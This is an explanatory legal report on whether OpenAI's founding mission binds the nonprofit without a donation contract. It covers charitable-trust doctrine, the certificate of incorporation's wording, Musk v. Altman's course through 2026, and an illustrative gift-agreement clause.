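# Can a founding mission bind a nonprofit AI lab without a contract? Charter documents, charitable-trust doctrine and donor reliance

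## OpenAI's founding, its donors and the lawsuit

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. Its founders raised donations to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) for public benefit rather than private gain. Ten years later, a for-profit company runs the business. The original nonprofit appoints the company's board and holds about a quarter of its shares, and Microsoft is also a major shareholder. Elon Musk, a co-founder and one of the largest early donors, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had broken the terms of his donations by turning a charity into a business. He had no signed donation agreement, so *Musk v. Altman* became the main test of whether a donor without a contract can hold a nonprofit AI developer to its founding mission.

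### Nonprofit corporations, trusts and tax exemption

A corporation is a legal person that is created when its founders file a document with a state. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders filed, that document is the certificate of incorporation ("the certificate"), which states the corporation's purposes. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and may receive dividends. If the company closes, they divide what is left after it pays its debts.

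A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It can charge for its services, pay competitive salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it cannot distribute that surplus to the people who run or fund it. A nonprofit hospital could spend its surplus on a new scanner, for example. Some nonprofits have members, who vote for directors but normally have no claim on the assets. Musk was both a director and a member of OpenAI until February 2018, according to OpenAI's (2025) motion for summary judgment, a request to end claims before trial on the ground that no material fact is in real dispute.

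A settlor creates a trust by transferring property to a trustee, who must hold and use it on the settlor's terms. In a charitable trust, those terms set a charitable purpose instead of naming individuals who benefit. Directors of a nonprofit corporation can usually amend its certificate, including its purposes, within limits set by state law, but a trustee cannot rewrite the settlor's terms and normally needs a court's permission to depart from them.

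A nonprofit corporation can also act as the trustee of a charitable trust. Most private American universities are nonprofit corporations, for example, but a university may hold one fund in trust for cancer research and spend the rest of its money on any of its activities. Musk claimed that OpenAI held his gifts in trust, like the cancer fund, while OpenAI answered that they were ordinary income.

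Tax exemption is a separate matter from either form. Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code frees a qualifying organization from income tax on its charitable work and lets its donors deduct their gifts. In outline, the organization has to meet these conditions:

- Its founding documents must limit it to charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes, and must commit its assets to such purposes if it dissolves.
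- Its actual activities must serve those purposes.
- None of its net earnings may go to insiders, and any benefit to other private parties must be incidental.
- It must stay out of election campaigns and do no more than a limited amount of lobbying.

These conditions do not tie an organization to one mission. A charity that moved from open-source AI research to medical research could keep its exemption, since both purposes qualify. The tax rules also allow a charity to own a for-profit subsidiary. The Internal Revenue Service enforces the conditions, and donors have no right to sue under them. OpenAI's case shows that a charity can change substantially and keep its exemption. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Ellen Aprill explains why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity after its 2025 restructuring. It is therefore not subject to the stricter rules for private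 foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company.

A donor gets no ownership stake in a nonprofit and no refund if it later disappoints. The money becomes the nonprofit's property, and the tax deduction depends on the donor having actually given it up. A donor can still limit what a gift is for. A restricted gift is confined to a use narrower than the charity's purposes as a whole, while a general-purpose gift can be spent on anything within those purposes. In either case, the state's Attorney General, who acts for the public, is primarily responsible for holding the charity to its duties.

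### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces the January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the federal case in Oakland, California, set out the undisputed history. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to public benefit and, with a qualification, to open-source technology.

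OpenAI announced at its launch that donors had committed $1 billion, but its tax filings show only about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. Musk gave roughly $38 million of that, or 29%. He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. The total implies about five quarterly gifts rather than eight, which is consistent with his testimony that he stopped them in 2017 once he grew suspicious. When he asked for an injunction in late 2024, Musk put his total at $44 million, but the court used the lower figure. The money reached OpenAI through intermediary charities, and OpenAI later based a defense on this.

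By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take more capital than donations could supply. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla; the other three appeared to favor a for-profit affiliate. In September he told them to make a firm commitment to stay or do something on their own, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed. Altman and Brockman answered with assurances about the nonprofit structure, and Musk's fraud claim rests largely on those assurances. He resigned from the board in February 2018 but agreed to keep donating and advising, and he paid just under $10 million more in rent before his last payment on September 14, 2020. In 2018 OpenAI also published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that readers often confuse with the certificate of incorporation, the document filed to create the corporation.

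In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Employees and investors could earn a return up to a cap, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. A company representative, testifying on OpenAI's behalf, put the cap "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit then moved all its employees to the for-profit side, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed. It kept control of the subsidiary and a claim on profits above the cap, but the laboratory that donors had funded was now part of an entity with investors. No evidence in the record suggested that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

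Microsoft became the largest of those investors. According to the ruling on FindLaw, it agreed to these investments:

| Date | Amount | Ceiling on Microsoft's return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | not stated |

The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one OpenAI model, which OpenAI could not release as open source during that year.

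The capped structure lasted until 2025. OpenAI had planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring on October 28. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must pursue a stated public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Board chair Bret Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the change, that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit".

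That control consists mainly of the right to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. But OpenAI's *Our structure* shows that the two boards initially had nearly the same members. Every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, and a second was to leave that board within a year. This overlap makes the right to replace the company's directors less useful, because the Foundation's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves.

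The restructuring also replaced capped profit interests with ordinary shares. At closing the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion over five years, held roughly 27%, a stake Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion. Musk had supplied well over a quarter of the early donations, but as a donor he had no stake. He never claimed one, and in March 2019 he had asked Altman to say publicly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

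OpenAI's nonprofit reported about $7.6 million in grants on its 2024 tax return and entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. A year later its stake was worth $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that takes the figure from a tax filing the newspaper obtained. The figure is not directly comparable with the $130 billion at closing because it includes $26.8 billion for rights to further shares, chiefly a warrant that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Without those rights, the stake was worth $140.2 billion.

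The stake has probably grown in value but shrunk as a percentage since then. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. These are estimates based on the percentage OpenAI published for the October 2025 closing. The percentage may fall further because OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, though the timing is undecided (Inside Philanthropy, 2026).

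These sums make the nonprofit far richer than any donor in 2016 could have expected, and it still appoints the company's board, so it is harder to argue that someone emptied the charity. Musk's complaint, however, was about purpose. He said he had paid for an open-source laboratory that would stay nonprofit, and a large endowment with shares in a closed, profit-making laboratory is different, however much good its grants do.

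### Three possible grounds, and what the courts did

With no contract to enforce, three other legal grounds might bind a nonprofit AI developer to the mission on which it raised money.

The most obvious constraint is the certificate of incorporation, which states the corporation's purposes. Directors may not simply ignore those purposes, but how far the certificate binds them depends on what its wording requires, how easily the board can amend it, and whether a donor has any right to enforce it.

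A charitable trust would be more binding because the board could not remove its terms by amendment, but it would cover only particular property, here Musk's gifts and perhaps whatever OpenAI made with them. For a trust to exist, Musk must have given for a specific purpose and not simply to support OpenAI's work in general. He also needs standing, the right to bring that particular claim to court.

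The last ground is reliance. If the founders told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and he kept donating because he believed them, he may have a remedy for fraud or unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit at another's expense when fairness requires giving it up). Such a claim concerns the wrong done to one donor, so it could succeed even if the mission bound nobody, and success would not necessarily return the lab to its original course.

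Musk raised the trust and reliance arguments in court, along with many others. He and xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023, brought 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders, and the judge dismissed many of them early. She split the rest into two phases, taking the dispute over the nonprofit's mission first and leaving the competition-law claims for later. The main steps were these:

- February 29, 2024: Musk sued in state court in San Francisco.
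- June 11, 2024: He withdrew that suit, the day before a hearing on the defendants' request to throw it out.
- August 5, 2024: He filed a new suit in the federal court for the Northern District of California.
- March 2025: Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on.
- January 15, 2026: She refused OpenAI summary judgment on four claims (breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment), which decided only that they needed a trial. One claim against Microsoft, for aiding and abetting a breach of duty, also survived.
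- May 18, 2026: A nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The jury deliberated for two hours after a three-week trial. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the filing deadline, so they never decided whether a trust existed or whether anyone had deceived Musk. Musk said afterwards that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

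## Why there was no donation contract to enforce

A contract would have been the simplest way for Musk to hold OpenAI to its mission, and he tried to prove that he had one. A contract requires one side to accept the other's offer, and each side to give or promise something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The terms must also be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. If a laboratory agrees to pay a cloud company $1 million for a year of computing, all of these elements are easy to identify.

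A gift usually lacks the exchange that a contract requires, because the donor gets nothing back except thanks and perhaps a tax deduction. The charity's plans are the donor's reason for giving, but the charity has not promised to carry them out in return for the money. A donor can turn a gift into a contract by asking for such a promise in exchange, such as one to spend the money only on published research. The hard cases are those in which a donor gave because of the plans a charity described, and nobody said whether those plans were a promise.

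People can also make a contract without putting it into words. An express contract is spoken or written, while a contract implied in fact arises from conduct. For example, someone who sits in a barber's chair and accepts a haircut has agreed to pay, even if neither person mentioned money. Such a contract is still an agreement and needs the same parts as any other. Under unjust enrichment, also called quasi-contract, a court can order repayment even if the parties never agreed on anything.

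### The "founding agreement"

Musk's first lawsuit led with a contract claim. In the state-court *Complaint* (2024), his lawyers defined a "Founding Agreement" between Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity and would be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". They alleged that, in exchange, Musk gave tens of millions of dollars, advised on research and recruited scientists.

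No document had that title. Musk's lawyers assembled the agreement from the certificate and messages among the founders, especially an exchange on June 24, 2015. In it, Altman proposed an AI lab in which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Although that looks like an offer and an acceptance, the passages Musk's lawyers quoted name no sum for him to pay, and "for the good of the world" is a vague standard for a judge to apply. OpenAI did not exist until December 8 of that year, so Musk also needed to show that the corporation later took on Altman's promise. The certificate does not show that. It commits OpenAI to seek to open source its technology "when applicable", which is looser than the term his lawyers said the certificate recorded.

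When Musk sued again in federal court in August 2024, he put fraud first and moved contract down to the sixth and seventh claims. OpenAI's lawyers called what remained the "carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'", according to Fortune (2024). Musk had also changed his account of the agreement's terms. In the express-contract claim, which appears in HackerNoon's *Musk Claims OpenAI Violated Original Partnership Deal* (2024), he placed the agreement in written correspondence from 2015 and alleged a promise to make the technology "largely open source". By the time the judge ruled on an amended version, Musk was relying on emails from 2015 to 2019. These changes in the alleged wording and date make it hard to call the contract definite.

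Musk pleaded an implied contract as a fallback, arguing that the parties' conduct showed an agreement (HackerNoon, *Musk Seeks Damages for Breach of Implied Partnership with OpenAI*, 2024). He cited the roughly $44.8 million he gave and his help recruiting staff. He also cited OpenAI's early practice of publishing its research and the commitments it repeated in the certificate, the OpenAI Charter and public announcements. He said each side knew or had reason to know that the other would take this conduct as an agreement.

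Gonzalez Rogers first weighed the emails in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (March 2025). Apart from them, she wrote, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". Several items on Musk's list contained no terms. In one email he congratulated the founders on a great beginning, and in another he worried about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The list also included his social media posts from 2023 and 2024, years after his last payment. She found it "debatable" whether all this amounted to a contract or a charitable trust, and called his chance of success "a toss-up".

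The best evidence for a contract is probably the September 2017 exchange between Musk and Altman. Musk demanded "a firm commitment to stay" before he paid any more, which reads like an offer of money for a promise. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", which is not clearly a commitment. Neither man said how long OpenAI would have to stay a nonprofit or how much Musk would pay. Musk also threatened only to stop giving and did not accuse anyone of breaking an existing agreement, although the founders had spent weeks discussing a for-profit structure. The judge noted evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

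Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed the express-contract claim on May 1, 2025, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that a plaintiff must show a contract, the plaintiff's own performance or an excuse for not performing, a breach, and resulting harm. She cited California's definition of an express contract as one "stated in words". Both sides accepted that no single document was the contract, but Musk argued that the emails together were. She disagreed and did not let him amend the claim.

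That reasoning is thin, because people can make a contract by email and spread its terms over several messages, and she did not say which part of a contract was missing. Most likely, the emails never stated a definite promise in exchange for the money, but that is an inference from the emails, and she did not hold it.

The judge let the implied-contract claim continue, but she did not find that a contract existed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Proving a contract at trial would have been difficult, because most of the conduct Musk described would look the same without one. Donors often fund charities whose aims they share, and a laboratory that believed in open research would have published its early models anyway. OpenAI did not disclose any agreement with Musk in its 2016 application for tax exemption,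 which is some evidence that it did not think it had one.

The judge required Musk to choose between his overlapping theories, and on October 9, 2025 he dropped the implied-contract claim and kept unjust enrichment, according to the ruling on FindLaw. As a result, no jury weighed that evidence as a contract claim. Musk still argued that OpenAI had broken an implied agreement, but he no longer had to prove every element of a contract.

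By dropping the contract claim, Musk gave up the specific performance he had sought under it, an order making OpenAI keep its promises, whereas unjust enrichment is a claim to recover a benefit. He also lost his claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract, because he conceded in January 2026 that it depended on the contract claim.

### What a written gift agreement would have supplied

People who give large sums to universities and hospitals often sign a gift agreement first. The clause below illustrates what such an agreement might contain for a nonprofit AI laboratory, though a real one would need a lawyer in the relevant state.

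> (1) *Purpose.* The Laboratory must use the Gift only for AI research whose results, including code and model weights, it publishes within 12 months. It may withhold a result if its board finds in writing that publication would create a serious safety risk. (2) *Reports.* The Laboratory must keep separate accounts for the Gift and report to the Donor each year for ten years on what it spent and published. It must give the Donor 90 days' written notice of any Change of Course. (3) *Change of Course.* A Change of Course occurs if the Laboratory uses the Gift for another purpose, or if within ten years it transfers most of its intellectual property or research staff to an entity that can pay profits to investors. (4) *Gift-over.* On a Change of Course, the Laboratory must pay the unspent Gift, and a sum equal to the part it has spent, to [named charity] for similar research. No money returns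 to the Donor. (5) *Enforcement.* The Donor and [named charity] may each sue to enforce these terms, including for an order that the Laboratory perform them. The Laboratory cannot change them by amending its certificate of incorporation.

The purpose term makes this a restricted gift, and a judge can apply it by checking whether the laboratory published a result in time. Musk's alleged agreement also had a safety exception, but it didn't establish who decided when the exception applied. Under the terms of this gift, the board makes that decision and has to leave a record of it.

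The reporting term is meant to keep a donor informed. When OpenAI moved nearly all its intellectual property and staff to the for-profit side in 2019, no written agreement required anyone to tell Musk. Reports can also hurt a donor, since one who receives clear notice and waits to sue will find it harder to claim later that the change was a surprise. But California gives a donor four years to sue on a written contract, compared with two on an unwritten one.

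The model clause defines a change of course because a donor and a charity can honestly disagree about whether a new structure serves the original mission. OpenAI, for example, described its 2019 subsidiary as a way to raise capital for its mission. That argument would not matter under the model clause, because the transfer itself would trigger the clause.

A reversion returns a gift to the donor if the charity breaks a condition, while a gift-over sends it to another charity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its injunction ruling that California courts prefer to treat a gift as a trust, and enforce forfeitures such as these only if the gift document expressly provides for them. The donor in *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 California case, had included a gift-over that would send the money for a professorship to another medical school if UCLA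 failed to meet the conditions.

The gift-over also covers money the laboratory has already spent. A term covering only unspent money would have been nearly worthless to Musk, because OpenAI spent donations on salaries and rent. Even having to repay the full gift would not deter a laboratory that had become rich. Musk's $38 million is about 0.03% of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake after the 2025 restructuring, so OpenAI could have repaid it without changing course. A donor could ask for a share of whatever the laboratory builds with the gift, but few laboratories would sign that, and later investors would object.

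The enforcement term therefore matters more than the money. It lets the donor ask a court to order performance and avoids much of the dispute over standing that Musk faced. Naming the other charity gives a second party a reason to sue, which helps if the donor dies or loses interest. The last sentence of the clause prevents the board from removing the restriction by changing the laboratory's stated purposes.

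A donation contract binds only the parties who sign it, so a contract covering Musk's gifts would also have needed the cooperation of the intermediary charities that passed them on.

### The cost to the donor's tax deduction

A donor who keeps too much control may not have made a gift for tax purposes. Under Treasury regulations, if a later event could undo a gift, the donor can deduct it only if the chance of that event is "so remote as to be negligible" on the day of the gift. A gift that reverts to the donor if an AI laboratory turns commercial might fail this test. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was already proposing that a nonprofit's staff "get startup-like compensation if it works", according to the emails in Musk's state-court *Complaint*.

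A gift-over to another charity is usually safer because the money stays with a charity, which is why the model clause returns nothing to the donor. Limiting a gift to research within the charity's purposes is also normal. The risk grows if the donor can take the money back, redirect it at will or use it for private benefit.

Musk's lawyers estimated in the same filing that the deduction saves a donor about 50 cents in tax for each dollar given. By that estimate, losing the deduction on $38 million would cost a donor about $19 million in additional tax. Musk's agreements with Vanguard and Fidelity, which administered the funds he gave through, described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable" (FindLaw's text of the January ruling quotes the phrase). Those words governed his gifts to the intermediaries, and the parties disputed what they meant for his claims against OpenAI.

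### Should a sophisticated donor live with the result?

Musk had lawyers, money and bargaining power, and could easily have obtained a gift agreement. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*, reported that Gonzalez Rogers pressed this point at a hearing that February, saying it was "just a lot of money" to put in "on a handshake". Fairness also supports requiring a written agreement, because employees, later donors and investors cannot plan around a condition that exists only in one donor's understanding of old emails. When Microsoft agreed to invest in 2019, it got its terms in writing, including the cap on its return.

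Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust" and that the two were very close. Many founders could say the same, and a person who gives to a charity he is helping to set up rarely thinks of it as the other side of a deal. Musk was OpenAI's co-chair, so he would have been negotiating partly with himself, and he could expect to protect the mission through his board seat. In the first months, there was also no corporation to sign a contract with.

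That explains 2015 and 2016 better than the years after. Once he grew suspicious in 2017, he accepted friendly emails when he could have demanded a signed agreement. After he left the board, he was an outside donor with no vote, yet he kept paying OpenAI's rent without written terms.

The objection is a good reason for courts not to invent a contract for a donor who could easily have written one. It is a weaker argument against a charitable trust, which protects the public's interest in the gift as well as the donor's, because the public had no chance to negotiate.

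## What the certificate of incorporation binds a nonprofit to do

Musk had no gift agreement, but OpenAI's certificate of incorporation already limited how it could use its money before he donated any. Jonathan Levy signed and filed the certificate in Delaware on December 8, 2015. The certificate covers everything the corporation owns, while a gift agreement covers only one gift. If a corporation acts outside its stated purposes (*ultra vires*, or "beyond its powers"), a court can stop it. How well this protects a mission depends on how the purposes are worded, and OpenAI's were worded loosely.

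### The founding documents in order of legal force

By the time Musk stopped paying in 2020, OpenAI had described its mission or rules in at least five documents, listed here from most to least binding.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation (December 2015) | The board, by filing an amendment in Delaware | The state, directors and members |
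| Bylaws (January 2016) | The members, who are the directors | Mainly directors and members |
| Tax-exemption application (September 2016) | OpenAI, by reporting new activities to the Internal Revenue Service | The Internal Revenue Service |
| Launch post (December 2015) | OpenAI, by publishing something else | Nobody as a rule, but a litigant can use it as evidence |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | OpenAI, by revising it | Nobody as a rule, except the parties to contracts that adopt it |

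In Delaware, a bylaw that conflicts with the certificate is void. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's charity regulator, contains such a conflict. The attached certificate says the corporation "shall not have any members", while the attached bylaws make every director a member. This makes little practical difference because the same people vote in either capacity. The members elected the directors, and only they could amend the bylaws, so the board chose its own successors and wrote its own rules. A director who left the board, as Musk did in February 2018, immediately lost his membership.

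Under one of its bylaws, OpenAI keeps "complete control and discretion over the use of all contributions it receives" unless the board decides otherwise in a particular case. This is some evidence that donors gave without conditions. But the board can use its discretion only for the purposes in the certificate, and a general bylaw probably could not cancel a restriction that OpenAI had accepted with a particular gift.

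OpenAI described its plans to the Internal Revenue Service in its tax-exemption application, and the agency granted the exemption in November 2016. In the California form, OpenAI described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wrote that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. Its president signed under penalty of perjury, but an honest description of current plans is not a promise to keep them. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) repeated the line about financial return, although OpenAI's staff by then worked for a subsidiary with investors.

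OpenAI had used the same line in its launch post of December 11, 2015. The post was not legally binding, but a donor might rely on it, and a judge might use it to interpret unclear words in the certificate. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from law professors, former OpenAI employees and others who opposed the restructuring, explains that courts read a certificate much as they read a contract. Delaware judges apply the plain meaning unless the text is ambiguous. California judges are more willing to consider outside evidence, as long as the words can reasonably have the meaning that evidence supports.

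The OpenAI Charter, which has the most solemn language of the five, declares that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In it, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI never filed the Charter as part of its certificate, and the Charter acquired legal force mainly through contracts. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs a company in its for-profit structure, puts the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. This protects OpenAI against investors who complain about low returns, but a donor is not a party to the agreement and cannot sue under it.

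### How the purposes changed in 2020

OpenAI replaced the 2015 purposes on April 23, 2020, nine months after Microsoft's first investment. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations compared the two versions in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked California to intervene. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2015 certificate | 2020 certificate |
|---|---|---|
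| Specific purpose | "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Means | Funding | "conducting and/or funding" AI research |
| Safety | Not mentioned | OpenAI "may" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely |
| Public benefit | The technology "will benefit the public" | Unchanged |
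| Openness | OpenAI will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | OpenAI will "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |
| Private gain | Not organized for anyone's private gain | Unchanged |

OpenAI's 2015 certificate does not mention AGI. Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity became its legal purpose only in 2020, two years after that mission appeared in the OpenAI Charter. In its counterclaims against Musk, however, OpenAI (2025) pleaded that this had been its "one mission" since December 2015. That is reasonable as history, because the founders did discuss AGI from the beginning.

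The old open-source commitment was weak, although its removal has drawn the most criticism. "Seek to" requires an effort, not a result. "When applicable" is harder to interpret. It could mean whenever OpenAI has something worth releasing, whenever release would benefit the public, or whenever the board thinks fit. FindLaw's text of the January 2026 ruling quotes the commitment without "when applicable," which makes it look firmer than it was.

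The 2020 certificate kept the qualifier but changed the verb from "open source" to "distribute." Open-sourcing software means publishing the code so that others can use and modify it, while a company can distribute software by selling access and keeping the code secret. OpenAI could therefore count ChatGPT as distribution, and its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cites the product's 500 million users as evidence that OpenAI was spreading the benefits of AI.

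The 2020 purpose is more demanding in other respects. A corporation could satisfy the 2015 purpose by making grants for useful AI research, even if AGI turned out badly. The 2020 purpose requires it to pursue a particular outcome for everyone.

### What each version would forbid

Neither certificate requires OpenAI to publish every model. Under the 2015 wording, it could withhold a model for safety reasons, as it initially did with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. A permanent policy of secrecy for commercial reasons would be harder to defend, because OpenAI would no longer be seeking to open source anything.

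The one-year exclusive license in Microsoft's July 2019 deal is the best test of the 2015 certificate, because OpenAI granted it while that certificate was in force. The nonprofit was a party, so it cannot attribute the deal to its subsidiary alone. OpenAI could argue that the deal funded research that would benefit the public and only briefly delayed open-sourcing one model. That argument probably satisfies the certificate's "when applicable" qualifier, though much depends on whether the board intended to release the model after the delay. The 2020 wording would clearly permit the same deal.

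Both certificates allow a for-profit subsidiary. The ban on private gain applies to the nonprofit's own purposes and does not stop it from owning a business. Even the petitioners, who wanted the state to sue, called the 2019 structure "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. OpenAI compared itself to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes Firefox and takes revenue from businesses such as Google. The comparison supports using a subsidiary, but it gives less support for paying profits to investors, because the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright.

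Article Five of the 2015 certificate bars any part of the corporation's income or assets from benefiting a private person. Investors' capped returns come from the subsidiary's profits, so paying them does not by itself break this rule. The nonprofit would break it by transferring valuable technology for less than it is worth.

The price of the 2019 transfer therefore matters more than the cap. OpenAI told California that the nonprofit had received a capped stake equal to the technology's fair market value, based on an independent valuation, as well as a claim on profits above the caps. The petitioners doubted that the terms were fair, noting that the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money before the nonprofit shared in the gains. A high cap does not prove that the price was low, since most start-ups never return anything close to 100 times the investment. But the technology's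 value in 2019 was very uncertain, and the deal is hard to judge without the valuation.

Neither certificate mentions control of a subsidiary. Under the 2015 purposes, OpenAI could arguably have sold the laboratory at a fair price and funded AI research with the proceeds. The 2020 purpose makes such a sale harder to justify, because a nonprofit that controls a leading AI company can do more to shape AGI than one that only makes grants.

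Not for Private Gain made this argument against OpenAI's December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the for-profit and supported health care, education and science. The letter compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. OpenAI could answer that its 2020 certificate expressly allows it to pursue its purpose by funding research, but that provision would cover grants for AI safety and hardly a general program of health and education.

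OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, so no court had to decide whether the plan was lawful. The mission now appears in a second certificate, that of the new public benefit corporation. Not for Private Gain's *November Update* (2025) reports that the Attorneys General required the corporation to adopt the charitable mission as its public benefit goal.

### The rule that dedicates assets to the stated purposes

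Courts treat a charity's property as dedicated to the purposes in its certificate, even when donors attached no conditions. This prevents a charity from stating one purpose and spending its money on another.

The leading California case is *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), in which a nonprofit corporation that housed elderly people sued the county to recover property tax. To qualify for an exemption, Pacific Home had to show that it had irrevocably dedicated its property to charity. The California Supreme Court held that it had, because a corporation organized solely for charitable purposes accepts all its assets for those purposes, whether or not the donors mention them. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* quotes the court's conclusion that Pacific Home could not "legally divert its assets to any purpose other than charitable purposes".

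California courts describe a charitable corporation's assets as "impressed with a charitable trust". The duty comes from the corporation's declared purposes, as it would come from the settlor's terms in an ordinary trust. Article Five of OpenAI's certificate also expressly makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in Article Three.

*Pacific Home* prevents a charity from turning its property over to private use. It does not settle whether a charity may move from one good cause to another, which is closer to what Musk accused OpenAI of doing. *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 California Court of Appeal decision, is more useful on that point. A nonprofit corporation founded by Franciscan nuns had run a hospital in Los Angeles for decades. It leased the hospital to another operator and planned to spend much of the rent on outpatient clinics in poor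 neighborhoods, and the Attorney General, Evelle Younger, objected.

The court ruled that the corporation could not abandon the hospital in favor of clinics, because it held its assets mainly to run a hospital. Its articles of incorporation (the California name for a certificate) mentioned other charitable work, but the corporation had operated as a hospital and presented itself to the public as one. The judges did not doubt that clinics would help people, but wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use".

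That reasoning could help OpenAI's critics, because the court looked at the charity's conduct as well as its articles. OpenAI's launch post and its early practice of publishing research might count as evidence of its real purpose. But OpenAI still develops AI, so it is more like a hospital that changed how it treated patients than one that closed. The argument is stronger against the December 2024 plan, in which the nonprofit would have left AI development to others and taken up different charitable work.

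In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), by contrast, Delaware's highest court judged a family foundation's directors by corporate law instead of the stricter rules for trustees. The foundation had exchanged stock with family members who controlled it, and the state's Attorney General, Charles Oberly, challenged the exchange as self-dealing. The court found the exchange fair and let it stand.

The court also recognized a limit that ordinary companies do not face. Because the foundation existed for a "limited charitable purpose", those in control had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that posed a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals would violate the certificate and exceed the corporation's powers. This test gives directors more discretion than *Queen of Angels* does. A board that honestly believes a subsidiary will advance its mission can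 choose badly without breaking the law, and judges are reluctant to second-guess it. Giving up control of the laboratory altogether would be easier to challenge as a threat to the charitable goals.

### Can the board rewrite the purposes?

Charities sometimes need new purposes. The March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after vaccines had nearly eliminated the disease in the United States. If a certificate could never change, charities like this would have to close or keep raising money for a solved problem. But a mission the board can amend at any time does little to constrain the board. The law can address both concerns by letting the board change the purposes for future gifts while keeping existing property under the old ones.

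California broadly follows this compromise. Its nonprofit law lets a charitable corporation amend its articles to include anything the original articles could lawfully have contained. The limit on existing assets comes mainly from the courts. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), trustees of a college objected to its change from osteopathy to conventional medicine. The California Supreme Court wrote that a charity must use contributions "only for the purposes for which they were received in trust". A charity that changes its purposes would therefore have to keep older assets for the old purposes or, if those purposes had become impossible or impractical, ask a court to modify them.

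Delaware law lets a corporation without stock change its purposes by a majority vote of its whole governing body unless its certificate requires more, and OpenAI's 2015 certificate did not. In August 2017 the three directors were Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, so Altman and Clark could together have rewritten the mission over Musk's objection. Musk no longer had a vote when OpenAI amended its certificate in 2020.

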